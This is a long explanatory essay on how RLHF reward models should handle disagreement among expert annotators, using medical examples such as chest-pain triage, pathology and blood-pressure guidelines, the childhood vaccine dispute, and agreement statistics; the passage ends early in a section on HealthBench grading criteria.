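# Whose Judgement a Reward Model Should Learn From When Experts Disagree

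## How a reward model learns from experts who disagree

AI companies train their chat models partly on human judgements. People compare or score the models' answers, and a second model, called the reward model, learns to predict those judgements. Its predictions then guide the chat model's training. For medical questions, the judges are often doctors, who often disagree.

Suppose a patient writes that their chest has felt tight on the stairs for two weeks and asks whether this can wait for an appointment next month. An AI system drafts two answers. In answer A, it advises the patient to go to an emergency department today. In answer B, it advises them to see a doctor this week and lists signs that would justify calling an ambulance. Of ten doctors who compare the answers, seven prefer A and three prefer B. Whose judgement should the reward model learn?

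### From votes to a score

The ten votes are preference data, meaning records of which of two AI answers a person judged better, or of the scores a person gave to answers. Developers usually train on such data with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) divides into four steps. First, people called annotators rank a model's answers. Second, if several people judged the same answers, the developer combines their rankings. Third, the developer trains a reward model on the result so that it can score any answer, including answers nobody has judged. Fourth, reinforcement learning adjusts the language model to produce answers with higher scores. Some newer methods, such as direct preference optimization, train on the comparisons without a separate reward model, but the votes they use contain the same disagreements.

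To get from votes to scores, developers usually rely on the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952. It gives each answer a score $r$ and ties the scores to the chance that a person prefers one answer to the other:

$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A}+e^{r_B}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_A-r_B)}}$$

Seven votes out of ten put that chance at 0.7. Solving for the scores gives

$$r_A - r_B = \ln\frac{0.7}{0.3} = \ln\frac{7}{3} \approx 0.85$$

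A five–five split would give a gap of zero, and nine to one a gap of about 2.2. Only the gap has meaning, since adding five points to both scores changes no prediction. The developer therefore has to fix the zero point by convention, and *Alternative Strategies for Active Learning with Bayesian Bradley Terry Model* (2026) makes all the scores sum to zero. A real reward model is a neural network that fits many thousands of comparisons at once, so its gap would be close to 0.85 but seldom exactly that. *Moving Beyond Medical Exams*, a 2025 dataset of mental health questions annotated by clinicians, uses an extended version of the formula. *Distributional Preference Learning* (2023) showed that pooling votes like these over many answers yields the same ranking as a Borda count, a voting rule that gives an answer one point for each rival ranked below it on each ballot.

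The gap of 0.85 preserves the split in the sense that anyone can convert it back into 70%, but the next step of training may lose it. Reinforcement learning pushes the language model towards whatever scores higher, so a modest lead for A can produce a system that sends nearly everyone with a tight chest to an emergency department.

### What the score leaves out

Very different panels of doctors could have produced the same seven-to-three split, and the score gap would be 0.85 in each case. All ten might lean slightly towards A, so that each would choose it seven times out of ten if asked repeatedly. Seven might firmly prefer A and three firmly prefer B. Or four might prefer A and none prefer B, while the other six see no difference between the answers and happen to split evenly when forced to pick.

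*What Does Disagreement Mean?* (2026) shows that no estimator can separate real preferences from forced choices in anonymous two-way votes, because the data do not contain that distinction. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) cites a related result, that identifying the different types of annotator in a mixed group requires rankings of three or more answers rather than pairwise votes. *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) explains that two-way choices also determine the strength of a preference only relative to the amount of noise. If the true difference between A and B were twice as large and the doctors' choices twice as noisy, the votes would come out the same.

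According to *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?* (2026), a developer who fits one Bradley–Terry model to everyone's votes is assuming that the experts share one ranking and that their disagreements are noise. The developer could test that assumption by collecting the votes differently. Asking each doctor to make the same comparison more than once would show whether a split vote comes from doctors who waver or from two groups that firmly disagree, and a "no preference" button would identify the doctors who were only guessing.

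A study outside medicine gives an idea of how much a forced choice can hide. In *Hidden Consensus*, Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked 20 Malaysian participants to mark each of three AI answers as acceptable or not, with three people judging each prompt. On 85 of 107 prompts, at least two answers were each acceptable to two of the three people. Recording only the top answer would have hidden whether the others were acceptable. The participants were not experts, and two out of three is a thin majority. Still, the same could easily be true of the chest-pain case, where most of the seven doctors who chose A may have thought B was fine.

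### Four reasons to disagree

The three doctors who chose B may have lacked information. The message leaves out the patient's age, whether they smoke, whether the tightness ever comes on at rest and how far away the hospital is. Each doctor fills those gaps by imagining a patient. Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026), in *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, asked three psychiatrists to grade 360 AI answers to mental health prompts and then interviewed them. One listed factors that affect the risk, such as how isolated the person is and whom they might consult, and added that "we don't know these things about the user". More information might resolve this kind of disagreement, but asking more doctors would not.

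Experts may also disagree because one of them made a mistake. A tired doctor might read "two weeks" as "two years", or click the wrong box. A vote is an error in this sense if the doctor would take it back once shown the mistake.

Doctors can also differ in their beliefs about the facts. Two careful doctors who read the same message may have different estimates of how often new chest tightness on the stairs leads to a heart attack within days, and at most one of them is right. A large enough study of such patients could, in principle, settle the question.

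Disagreements about values can remain even when experts agree on the facts. Suppose all ten doctors agreed that one such patient in fifty is in immediate danger. They could still disagree about whether finding that patient is worth a frightening and expensive day in hospital for the other forty-nine, and no study of heart attacks could settle that. Jafari and colleagues found a real case of this in the grades for whether an AI answer made its own limits clear. One psychiatrist gave a high grade only if the answer explicitly reminded the user that it came from an AI and not a professional. Another, reading the same text, was satisfied if the answer did not pose as therapy and suggested professional help. But the stricter psychiatrist's standard rested partly on a belief about how varied and isolated the users are, so this disagreement also mixed values with facts.

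Expert disagreements usually have more than one kind of cause. In HealthBench, OpenAI's test of medical AI answers, doctors mark whether an answer meets a written requirement, called a rubric criterion. Borgohain and Mariathas (2026), in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, quote its makers' explanation of why the doctors disagree. The causes given include ambiguous conversations, which are a matter of missing information; perceived severity, which is mostly belief; and risk tolerance, which is mostly values, but they don't include plain error.

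### Level, pattern and occasion noise

Another way to sort disagreement ignores the reasons and looks at its shape. In their 2021 book *Noise*, the psychologist Daniel Kahneman and his co-authors Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein use the word for unwanted variation between judgements that ought to be identical. Wahid, Fuller and Fuentes (2024), in *Precision in the Face of Noise*, summarise the scheme for radiation oncologists. Bias is the average error, noise is the scatter, and the two add up as squares:

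$$\text{mean squared error} = \text{bias}^2 + \text{noise}^2, \qquad \text{noise}^2 = \text{level noise}^2 + \text{pattern noise}^2$$

Level noise is a constant difference between judges, such as when one oncologist always outlines a larger area for radiation than a colleague does. Pattern noise is a judge's own reaction to particular cases. *Noise is an underrecognized problem in medical decision making* (Dlugos, Mazwi and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a doctor who once missed an important diagnosis in a farmer and now sends every farmer with chest pain for an angiogram.

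Occasion noise is the part of pattern noise that varies from one moment to the next. In *Diagnostic Reproducibility* (2017), pathologists read the same 60 breast specimens twice, at least nine months apart. According to *Photon Absorption Remote Sensing Imaging of Breast Needle Core Biopsies*, they repeated their own diagnosis for 92% of invasive cancers and 84% of cancers still confined to the milk ducts, but only 53% of specimens with atypia, where cells look abnormal but are not cancer. In *Association of Primary Care Clinic Appointment Time With Opioid Prescribing*, Neprash and Barnett (2019) found that doctors prescribed opioids somewhat more often later in the workday and when appointments started late.

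Level noise doesn't affect a reward model trained on pairwise comparisons, because a strict doctor takes a point off both answers and still prefers the same one. It does affect the data when doctors score answers singly or mark them against a rubric. Pattern noise affects both kinds of data. When each doctor sees each case only once, as is normal, nobody can separate a doctor's lasting quirk from the effect of a bad afternoon. Borgohain and Mariathas therefore have to treat the two as a single remainder.

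Calling the variation "noise" also assumes that it is unwanted. A doctor who has thought hard about false alarms and consistently votes against sending people to hospital for mild symptoms will show up as pattern noise. Dlugos and colleagues note that some judgements are evaluative and have no true value to compare them with. A noise audit can measure how much doctors differ on such questions, but it can't show whether they should differ less.

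### Measuring agreement

Researchers report how far raters agree with an agreement statistic. The obvious one, the percentage of cases on which two raters match, flatters them, because two people who both say "no" most of the time will often match by luck. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the share of cases on which the raters agreed, and $p_e$ is the share expected if each had kept their own rate of "yes" but answered without regard to the case. *Computing Krippendorff's Alpha-Reliability* (Krippendorff, 2011) contains a ten-item example that also works for kappa. Suppose two doctors mark ten AI answers against one criterion. The first marks two answers as meeting it and the second marks four. They agree on one "met" and five "not met", so $p_o = 0.6$. By chance they would both say "met" with probability $0.2 \times 0.4 = 0.08$ and both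 say "not met" with probability $0.8 \times 0.6 = 0.48$, so $p_e = 0.56$. Kappa is $0.04/0.44$, or about 0.09, which means their agreement is only slightly better than chance.

Krippendorff's alpha starts from disagreement instead:

$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

$D_o$ is the disagreement observed within cases, and $D_e$ is the disagreement expected if all the marks were pooled, regardless of who gave them, and reassigned at random. Alpha works for any number of raters, for scales as well as categories, and with missing data. For the same ten answers it is 0.095, almost the same as kappa, but only because alpha includes a correction for small samples. With a thousand answers in the same proportions, kappa would still be 0.09 and alpha would be about 0.05. They would differ because the second doctor is more lenient, and kappa's baseline includes each rater's own habits, so part of that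 leniency doesn't lower kappa. Hayes and Krippendorff (2007), in *Answering the Call for a Standard Reliability Measure for Coding Data*, regard this as a flaw because systematic disagreement can raise kappa.

For numerical scores the common choice is the intraclass correlation, or ICC. It treats each score as the sum of an overall average, something due to the answer, something due to the rater's strictness, and a remainder, and it asks what share of the variance is due to the answers:

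$$\text{ICC}_{\text{agreement}} = \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{answers}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{answers}} + \sigma^2_{\text{raters}} + \sigma^2_{\text{rest}}}, \qquad \text{ICC}_{\text{consistency}} = \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{answers}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{answers}} + \sigma^2_{\text{rest}}}$$

The consistency form of the intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC) leaves out differences in how strict the raters are. The ICC has ten forms, and Koo and Li (2016), in *A Guideline of Selecting and Reporting Intraclass Correlation Coefficients for Reliability Research*, ask researchers to say which one they used.

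The choice of agreement statistic matters a good deal. If one doctor scores three answers 3, 4 and 5 and another scores them 1, 2 and 3, they rank the answers identically but differ by two points on each. The consistency intraclass correlation (ICC) is 1, the agreement ICC is 0.33 and Krippendorff's alpha is 0. If the gap were three points, alpha would be negative, even with the same ranking.

Something like this probably happened with the psychiatrists. On the "limits" grades their agreement ICC was 0.087 and their alpha was −0.203. The strict psychiatrist gave 92% of the answers a 2 out of 5, while the most lenient one's grades ran from 3 to 5. That difference in level is enough to push alpha below zero, so the negative alpha need not mean, as Jafari and colleagues take it to, that when one rater scored high the others scored low. The ICC, slightly above zero, suggests that their rankings,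 if anything, leaned the same way. In a study by the software company John Snow Labs, *Clinical Large Language Model Evaluation by Expert Review (CLEVER)* (Kocaman, Kaya and colleagues, 2025), three forms of the ICC gave −0.095, 0.076 and 0.143 for the same doctors' ratings of AI answers. Agreement was poor on all three, but the sign depended on the formula.

The right statistic depends on how the ratings will be used. *Inter-rater agreement in trait judgements from faces*, a study of how people rate photographs, notes that consistency between raters is enough for picking the top of a ranking, but selecting whatever passes a fixed mark also requires them to agree on the level. A reward model built from comparisons therefore needs consistency, while a rule that no answer below 3 may reach patients also needs agreement on the level.

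### What a doctor's vote is for

So far we have treated the ten doctors as if they were all measuring the same thing. Coyne argues that developers rarely say what their annotators are for, and distinguishes three roles. Annotators may extend the designers' judgement to cases the designers have no time for. They may supply evidence about a fact or about what a community thinks. Or they may hold authority, so that their decision counts because of whom they represent, whether or not it is correct. Each role calls for different people and a different way of combining their votes.

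| Role | Whom to recruit | Is agreement among annotators a good sign? | What to do with seven to three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extending the designers' judgement | People who judge as the designers would | Yes, and agreement with the designers even more so | Usually record A; the designers may overrule it |
| Evidence of a fact | Experts in the field | Yes | Usually record A |
| Evidence of a community's views | A representative sample of the community | Not necessarily | Record 70% |
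| Authority to decide | A random, representative sample of the public | Not necessarily | Depends on what is fair; majority rule is the usual starting point |

All three roles occur in practice. Coyne's example of the first is OpenAI's 2022 work on InstructGPT, whose researchers wrote that "we are aligning to our preferences". In the same year, Anthropic's researchers mostly let their annotators decide what "helpful" and "harmless" meant, which Coyne reads as a search for evidence. The example of authority is "jury learning", in which whoever deploys a model chooses which groups of annotators decide its output, and in what proportions.

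Coyne sees the correctness of a medication dose as clearly a question of fact, so it makes sense to ask doctors and hope they agree. The chest-pain vote is harder to classify because one click combines a doctor's estimate of the danger, a view about how much alarm is acceptable, and perhaps a liking for the tone of one answer. Coyne advises splitting such questions into parts and collecting judgements on each part separately, using a method that suits it. This costs more, and somebody still has to decide how much weight to give each part.

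On Coyne's account, authority comes from being a fair sample of the public, which ten doctors are not. Their training gives their votes extra weight on how dangerous the symptom is, but not on how much fear and inconvenience a patient should accept to rule the danger out.

### Rules for settling a split

Majority vote counts each expert equally and takes the most common label, which here is A. Seniority weighting gives more weight to experts with more experience, rank or standing, and could pick B if the three are the senior cardiologists. Evidence grading, such as medicine's GRADE system, ranks a claim by the quality of the studies behind it, not by who endorses it, so it would require a search for research on emergency referral. The alternative to these methods is to keep the disagreement in the model instead of picking a winner.

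With chest pain, the factual part can at least be checked later by seeing whether the patients turn out to have heart disease. That check may be missing in scalable oversight, the search for methods that let people judge AI work they could not reliably judge unaided.

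## How much doctors and guidelines differ

For about ninety years, researchers have measured how much doctors disagree, starting with decisions about tonsils. This research matters for reward models because doctors who compare two AI answers draw on the same habits they bring to real patients. If those habits vary a lot from one doctor or town to the next, their choices between AI answers will too.

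### Treatment rates

In 1938 the physician J. Alison Glover published tonsillectomy rates for schoolchildren in England and Wales. Rates in neighbouring districts differed several-fold, and Glover could not explain the gaps by poverty, overcrowding or climate. In one district, Hornsey, operations fell to roughly a tenth of their former number after a new school medical officer took over, with no sign that this harmed the children.

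The American Child Health Association went further in 1934 by sending the same children to one group of doctors after another. It started with 1,000 New York schoolchildren aged about 11. According to *Indications for tonsillectomy stratified by the level of evidence*, 61% had already had their tonsils removed. School doctors examined the other 390 or so and recommended surgery for 45%. A second group examined the children whom the first had passed as healthy, and recommended surgery for 46% of those. A third group examined the rest and recommended surgery for 44%. Only 65 of the 1,000 children still had their tonsils and no recommendation to remove them.

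If the doctors had been detecting a disease, the second group should have found few cases, because the first had already identified most of them. Instead, each group seems to have expected a certain share of any batch of children to need the operation. The exercise can't show which recommendations were right, since nobody had an independent test for whether a child's tonsils should come out. But it does show that a summary figure can mislead. The three panels disagreed about nearly half the children they had in common, even though they look well matched because each recommended the operation about 45% of the time.

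The best-known study of this kind began when John Wennberg, a doctor trained in epidemiology, was planning health services for Vermont and expected to find places with too little care. He and Alan Gittelsohn grouped the state's towns into 13 areas by the hospital residents used most, then compared surgery, admissions, staffing and spending per head. *The Dartmouth Atlas of Health Care* (Bronner and Goodman, 2022) reports that they found large differences on most measures, even though Vermont was small and rural and its population was much the same everywhere. Tonsillectomy rates ranged from 13 to 151 per 10,000 residents. In Stowe, 70% of children had lost their tonsils by age 15, against 20% in neighbouring Waterbury, according to *Braveheart*, a profile of Wennberg in Dartmouth Medicine. The medical journals rejected the paper, and *Science* published it in 1973.

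Areas with more surgeons had more surgery, and areas that spent more on care didn't have lower death rates. Wennberg and Gittelsohn said they could not tell whether the high-use areas were providing too much care or the low-use areas too little.

Later work in Maine clarified what the doctors disagreed about. Wennberg's group asked local doctors why some operated so much more often than others on men with enlarged but non-cancerous prostates. Bronner and Goodman report that some doctors operated early to prevent worse trouble later, while others operated only to relieve symptoms that bothered the patient. The first reason depends on a factual claim, which Michael Barry, Wennberg and colleagues tested in 1988 with a decision analysis. They found that for a typical 70-year-old, immediate surgery slightly shortened life expectancy but improved the quality of the remaining time. This weakened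 the case for operating early as prevention. It didn't settle when to operate for symptoms, because whether the trade is worth making depends on how much the symptoms bother the patient.

Tonsillectomy rates still vary widely. *Sociodemographic associations of geographic variation in paediatric tonsillectomy and adenoidectomy* (Tran, Liew and colleagues, 2021) notes a 6.5-fold difference in rates across Australia. In the UK between 2005 and 2016, only about one in eight of the children who had the operation met evidence-based criteria for it, and about six in seven of the children who met the criteria never had it.

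### Separating doctors from patients

Some differences in care between places are legitimate, because some places have sicker people. The Dutch study *Attributing practice variation by its sources* uses the standard terms, calling variation "warranted" when it follows patients' needs and "unwarranted" when it signals unmet need or misused resources. The two are hard to tell apart in hospital records.

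Raw comparisons can suggest an effect in the wrong direction. In *Impact of direct transfer to critical care on mortality*, an English study of emergency bowel cancer surgery, high-risk patients who went straight to critical care had 49% higher unadjusted odds of dying within 90 days than those who did not, probably because surgeons send their sickest patients there. Researchers therefore adjust for age, severity and other factors, and estimate how much variation chance alone would produce. Across 139 English hospitals, chance alone would put about 0.3 hospitals outside the widest limits on the researchers' chart, but after adjustment, 52 were outside them.

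Adjustment can only account for what somebody recorded, and a surgeon may notice frailty that isn't in the record. A stronger design compares doctors whose patients are assigned to them almost at random. Srinivasan, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Applying an implementation science lens to understand physician-level variation*, studied six Toronto hospitals where the doctor on call assigns new patients to colleagues in roughly this way. Among 204 doctors and 44,371 patients, the doctor accounted for 7.4% of the variation in length of stay, and for 5.1% after adjustment for patients' characteristics. Most of the variation in hospital stays comes from illness and luck, but within single hospitals, average stays under doctors near the top and bottom of the range still differed by 50 to 108 hours.

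Researchers can also attribute regional variation to the wrong doctors. In the Netherlands, *Considering the full care pathway in regional variation* followed 272,790 children through the steps that lead to ear surgery. Regional variation, measured as the spread relative to the average, was 0.110 for visits to a family doctor, 0.179 for referrals and 0.239 for operations. Comparing only surgery rates would have made surgeons appear responsible for all of the variation, when part of it began with the family doctors.

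*Variation in Emergency Department Physician Admitting Practices and Subsequent Mortality* (Coussens and Ly, 2024) is the study closest to the chest-pain example. It covers 2.1 million visits to 105 US Department of Veterans Affairs emergency departments by people with chest pain, shortness of breath or abdominal pain. Within one department, the doctor a patient sees depends largely on who is working, but some shifts and rooms get sicker people. So Coussens and Ly predicted each patient's chance of admission from the department, room, hour, day, month and year, and the patient's age, sex and triage score. Then, for each doctor, they averaged the difference between the actual decisions and the predictions. A doctor who admitted half of a group of patients with a predicted rate of 41% would score nine percentage points above average.

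This isolates the doctor's effect only if the patients are otherwise alike. To test that, Coussens and Ly left a score of each patient's earlier illnesses out of their analysis and checked it afterwards. Doctors who admitted more people did not have patients with worse scores.

For chest pain, doctors at the 90th percentile of admission rates admitted 56.6% of patients, while those at the 10th percentile in the same department admitted 32.6%. Which doctor a patient saw explained 9.3% of the variation in admissions, more than the patient's age (5.8%) or triage score (4.4%). Patients of the high-admitting doctors were no less likely to die within a month or a year. Patients of the low-admitting doctors spent less time in hospital over the following 30 days (1.54 days on average, against 1.96), so their doctors were not just delaying admissions.

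This is good evidence that the extra admissions saved few lives, though Coussens and Ly point out that admission might still reassure patients or prevent illness short of death. Their patients were 63 on average and nine in ten were men, so the result may not hold for other groups. Coussens and Ly also couldn't say why the doctors differed. Doctors who admit fewer people may be better at spotting who is ill, in which case their votes on an AI answer deserve more weight. Or they may see the same danger as their colleagues but tolerate more of it, in which case their votes express a value judgement about how much risk is acceptable.

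Either way, the habit would show up in preference data. Suppose, as a rough approximation, that doctors voted for the "go to the emergency department" answer as often as they admit people with chest pain. A panel of doctors who admit at the 90th-percentile rate would favour it by 56.6% to 43.4%, a Bradley–Terry score gap of +0.27. A panel at the 10th percentile would reject it, with a gap of −0.73. The reward model would learn opposite preferences from two groups of qualified doctors who work in the same hospital.

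The doctors who admitted more people with chest pain also tended to admit more people with shortness of breath (the correlation was 0.73). Pairwise comparison cancels out a grader's strictness but not this kind of caution, because a cautious doctor will still prefer the more cautious answer.

*Pediatric Emergency Care Variation* (2026) disputes that such variation is a fault. It argues that large datasets leave out the reasons behind individual decisions, and that comparing doctors with their peers can discourage the flexible judgement that expertise consists of. This is a fair point about any single case, but it doesn't so easily explain why one doctor's admission rate stays high over hundreds of patients similar to those other doctors see.

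### Diagnoses

Whether a doctor admits a patient depends partly on how many beds are free and how much risk the doctor will accept. A diagnosis should be closer to a question of fact, especially when all the doctors are looking at the same piece of tissue.

In a 2015 study by Joann Elmore and colleagues, 115 American pathologists each read 60 breast biopsies from a set of 240. Of the 6,900 readings, 75.3% matched the diagnoses agreed by a panel of three specialists. Andrew Beck of Harvard Medical School noted in *Progress in Medicine* (2015) that agreement varied widely by diagnosis. It was 96% for invasive cancer, 87% for harmless tissue, 84% for cancer confined to the milk ducts, and 48% for atypia, which means abnormal-looking cells that are not cancer.

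The overall figure depends heavily on which biopsies the researchers chose. Invasive cancer made up about 10% of the set and the other three categories about 30% each, so

$$0.1 \times 96 + 0.3 \times 84 + 0.3 \times 48 + 0.3 \times 87 \approx 75.3$$

Atypia is much rarer than that in ordinary practice. When Elmore's group reweighted the results in 2016 to match the biopsies American women have, they estimated that the panel would confirm about 92% of diagnoses. *Photon Absorption Remote Sensing Imaging of Breast Needle Core Biopsies* cites a check of real cases that found about the same level of disagreement, with 403 discrepancies in 4,950 biopsies, or 8%. Both 75% and 92% are correct, for different mixtures of easy and hard cases. Any agreement figure for a set of AI answers will also depend on the mixture.

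The three specialists on the panel first read the slides separately, and all three agreed on only 75% of them. They adjudicated the rest through discussion, so the panel's diagnosis was not ground truth either. A pathologist counted as wrong had disagreed with a negotiated diagnosis, which could have gone the other way on a borderline slide.

It helps to put these figures beside those from the 2017 study in which pathologists reread their own slides.

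| Diagnosis | Match with the specialist panel | Match with the pathologist's own earlier reading |
|---|---|---|
| Invasive cancer | 96% | 92% |
| Cancer confined to the milk ducts | 84% | 84% |
| Atypia | 48% | 53% |

Pathologists matched their own earlier diagnosis of atypia only slightly more often than they matched the panel's. The two columns measure slightly different things, but the comparison suggests that much of the disagreement over atypia comes from borderline slides, which the same pathologist can diagnose differently on different occasions, rather than from groups of pathologists with settled, opposing views. Emergency doctors, by contrast, had stable habits that differed from person to person.

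The American Psychiatric Association ran field trials before it published the fifth edition of its diagnostic manual, DSM-5, in 2013. Psychiatrists have no slide that a second doctor can reread, so two clinicians interviewed the same patient separately, between a few hours and two weeks apart. The kappa for their agreement on major depression was 0.28. In a collection of psychiatrists' views titled *DSM-5*, Florian Seemüller calls the reliability of the depression criteria very disappointing and lists higher kappas for other conditions, including 0.67 for post-traumatic stress disorder and 0.56 for bipolar I disorder.

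To see what 0.28 means, suppose that each clinician diagnoses depression in 30% of patients. If the first clinician has made the diagnosis, the chance that the second will make it too is

$$p + \kappa(1-p) = 0.3 + 0.28 \times 0.7 \approx 0.50$$

A patient diagnosed with depression at the first interview had about an even chance of getting the same diagnosis from the second clinician. That chance would have been 30% if the two clinicians had agreed only as often as luck would produce, and 77% if the kappa for depression had been as high as the one for post-traumatic stress disorder.

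*The Evolution of the Classification of Psychiatric Disorders* records that critics attacked the trials for results like this. The designers reasonably chose everyday clinicians and ordinary patients, many with several conditions, because they wanted to know how the criteria would work in ordinary clinics. Earlier trials had often used specially trained interviewers and clearer cases, or had let two raters watch one interview. When clinicians interview a patient separately, some of the disagreement comes from the patient, who may feel better a week later or tell the story differently. The 0.28 is therefore a harsh measure of the clinicians' skill, but it is still a fair estimate of how far anyone should trust a single clinician's label of depression.

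### Blood pressure

Clinical guidelines from different medical bodies conflict, just as individual doctors' judgements do. A developer who distrusts individual doctors might still train on guidelines instead, because medical bodies write them after reviewing the research, which should remove the effect of personal habits.

A 62-year-old with diabetes who takes one blood pressure drug and measures 136/84 might ask an AI system whether that is good enough. The August 2025 guideline from the American Heart Association and the American College of Cardiology sets a goal of below 130/80, so the reading is too high and the patient probably needs more treatment. The American Academy of Family Physicians' 2022 guideline strongly recommends a target of below 140/90, which the patient already meets. It also makes a weaker recommendation that doctors can consider going below 135/85 to prevent heart attacks.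 The choice of threshold affects many people. When the two heart organizations lowered their definition of high blood pressure to 130/80 in 2017, the share of American adults who met it rose from about 32% to 46%.

Much of the argument goes back to SPRINT, a trial published in 2015. Its researchers randomly assigned 9,361 people at raised risk of heart disease to aim for a systolic blood pressure (the first of the two numbers) below 120 or below 140. Over about three years, 5.2% of the group with the lower target had a heart attack, stroke, heart failure or a similar event, compared with 6.8% of the other group, and 3.3% died, compared with 4.5%. But serious side effects that the researchers linked to treatment, such as fainting and kidney injury, were more common with the lower target, at 4.7% compared with 2.5%.

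The two bodies partly disagree about the facts. The family physicians relied on a review that pooled SPRINT with other trials. It found that lower targets led to slightly fewer heart attacks and more side effects, with no clear reduction in deaths. SPRINT also excluded people with diabetes, and the patient in the example has diabetes. An earlier trial, ACCORD, had found no significant overall benefit for this group. A Chinese trial of about 12,800 people with diabetes has since found fewer heart attacks and strokes with the lower target, but it was published in 2024, too late for the 2022 guideline. Some of this conflict is therefore due to publication dates.

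Both bodies could accept SPRINT in full and still disagree. For every 1,000 people treated to the lower target, the trial had 16 fewer heart attacks, strokes and similar events, 12 fewer deaths and 22 more serious side effects. Most people would probably accept the side effects for the lower risk of death. But if the reduction in heart attacks were the only certain benefit, as the family physicians' reading suggests, a patient who dreads falls might well refuse the lower target.

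In 2017 the family physicians declined to endorse the heart associations' guideline, complaining among other things that its chair had also led SPRINT's steering committee. Cardiologists and family doctors may also read the same trial differently because cardiologists see the patients whose blood pressure went untreated, while family doctors see the ones who fainted on their third drug, though this is hard to prove.

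### Childhood vaccines

In the American conflict over childhood vaccines, the institutions matter most. For three decades the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the federal public health agency, and the American Academy of Pediatrics recommended nearly the same schedule. Both relied on a committee of outside experts, the Advisory Committee on Immunization Practices. According to Children's Hospital of Philadelphia's *Understanding the Seismic Shift in Maintaining Access to Vaccines in the U.S*, the committee used to meet monthly for one to two years before a vaccine was licensed, with professional societies taking part. It studied whom the disease affected, how well the vaccine worked, how safe it was and what doctors and the public thought of it.

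In June 2025 the health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., dismissed all the committee's members and began appointing new ones. In January 2026 the CDC cut the number of immunizations it recommends for every child from 17 to 11, according to CBS News' *Trump signs order directing CDC to align with assessment*. It began recommending some vaccines, including those against rotavirus, influenza, hepatitis A and hepatitis B, only for high-risk groups or after discussion between parents and doctors. The Academy continued to recommend them for all children.

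In an assessment comparing the United States with other wealthy countries, the health department argued that the country recommended more vaccines than its peers, that several of them, particularly Denmark, did well with fewer, and that a shorter list might restore public trust. The Academy replied that Denmark has universal health care and different disease risks, and that there was no new evidence about the vaccines' safety or effectiveness.

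Some of this dispute is about facts. Denmark can leave most newborns unvaccinated against hepatitis B because it reliably finds infected mothers during pregnancy. Researchers can measure whether American clinics do so reliably enough. They could also measure whether a shorter list raises trust, but the assessment included no direct test of that.

Whether to recommend a vaccine for every child depends partly on values when the disease is one like rotavirus. Before the vaccine, rotavirus put more than 50,000 American children in hospital each year but killed only a few dozen. A country could accept these figures and still decide that preventing mostly survivable illness doesn't justify a universal recommendation. The comparison with Denmark shows that competent health authorities can read the same trials and choose differently, but not that the United States should copy Denmark.

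The timing, though, reflects a change in 2025 in who made the decision and how, not facts or values. The Academy and other groups sued, arguing that the department had broken the law on how federal agencies must reach decisions. In March 2026 a federal judge halted the new schedule with a preliminary injunction, according to Techdirt's *U.S. District Court Issues Preliminary Injunction Against RFK, HHS* (2026). Law360's *Med Groups Slam HHS 'Red Herring' Bid To Fast-Track Appeal* reports that the department has appealed and that the medical groups accuse it of having stalled the appeal for months. In mid-2026 the advisory committee did not have enough members to hold a valid vote, as the title of CIDRAP's *Welcome! Everything is fine…except there is still no ACIP quorum* indicates.

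On August 10, 2026, President Trump signed an executive order telling the CDC to align its recommendations with the assessment. Mosbergen (2026), in *What Trump’s Executive Order Could Mean for Childhood Vaccines*, adds that the order calls for splitting the combined measles, mumps and rubella shot and pressures states to loosen their vaccine requirements. In *The White House Takes Another Shot at Changing U.S. Childhood Vaccine Recommendations* (2026), KFF expected little immediate effect because courts had blocked similar moves and more and more states were setting policy without the CDC. Brown (2026), in *Pediatricians and health officials are sidestepping Trump's CDC on vaccine advice*, describes paediatricians who also bypass the CDC by sending parents to other websites, including their own.

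If a developer's rule had been to follow the official guideline, an AI answer saying that every baby should get the rotavirus vaccine would have counted as right in December 2025, wrong in January 2026 and arguably right again in March, although rotavirus itself had not changed. Following the Academy would have given the developer a stable answer, but the developer would first have had to decide that the Academy was the better authority, and no guideline can settle that.

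### Where the panel comes from

A reward model trained around 1970 on the judgements of doctors in Stowe would have learned to favour answers that recommend tonsillectomy, while one trained in Waterbury, the next town, would have learned to favour answers that advise against it. The doctors on each panel could still have agreed very closely with one another. Recruiting fifty doctors from Stowe instead of five would have produced a more precise estimate of what Stowe doctors did, but it would not have shown whether children needed the operation.

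How doctors practise depends on their own habits as well as on where they work. Wennberg and Gittelsohn found that areas had a "surgical signature", with high rates of some operations and low rates of others, and that when a surgeon moved to another area, the pattern moved too. In Toronto, Srinivasan and colleagues concluded from interviews and observation that a hospital's culture shaped how its doctors saw their own role. Panel members therefore bring the customs of the hospitals where they trained and work, which a list of their qualifications doesn't show.

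The less common practice isn't necessarily right, however. Most of the British children who met the criteria for tonsillectomy didn't have one, so the evidence would have supported a minority of doctors who operated on such children, but not a minority who operated on everyone. A developer needs more than a vote count to tell these minorities apart. It should at least record where each doctor trained and works, and recruit from places where practice is known to differ. If the votes then split by hospital, the developer will know that they reflect local custom.

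## How far clinicians agree when they grade AI answers

Doctors might agree more when grading AI answers than they do on the ward, because they have only a text to read, with no patient to examine or bed to fill. Several research groups have tested this by giving the same AI answers to more than one clinician.

### HealthBench's criteria

OpenAI developed HealthBench with 262 physicians and released it in 2025. According to *ClinConsensus* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2026), the physicians wrote 48,562 criteria for 5,000 health conversations, most of which came from AI models rather than real patients. The median conversation has 11 criteria. A criterion can cover factual accuracy, suitable escalation or following instructions, among other things (*OpenAIs HealthBench in Action*, 2025). Each criterion is worth between −10 and +10 points, and those with negative points describe things an answer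 should avoid. An answer's score is the total points from the criteria it meets, divided by the most it could have earned.

For the patient with a tight chest, a physician might have written two criteria, "lists symptoms that call for an ambulance", worth 8 points, and "says the tightness is certainly harmless", worth −9. A doctor who grades with these criteria doesn't have to decide which answer is better overall, because whoever set the points has already decided how much each part counts.

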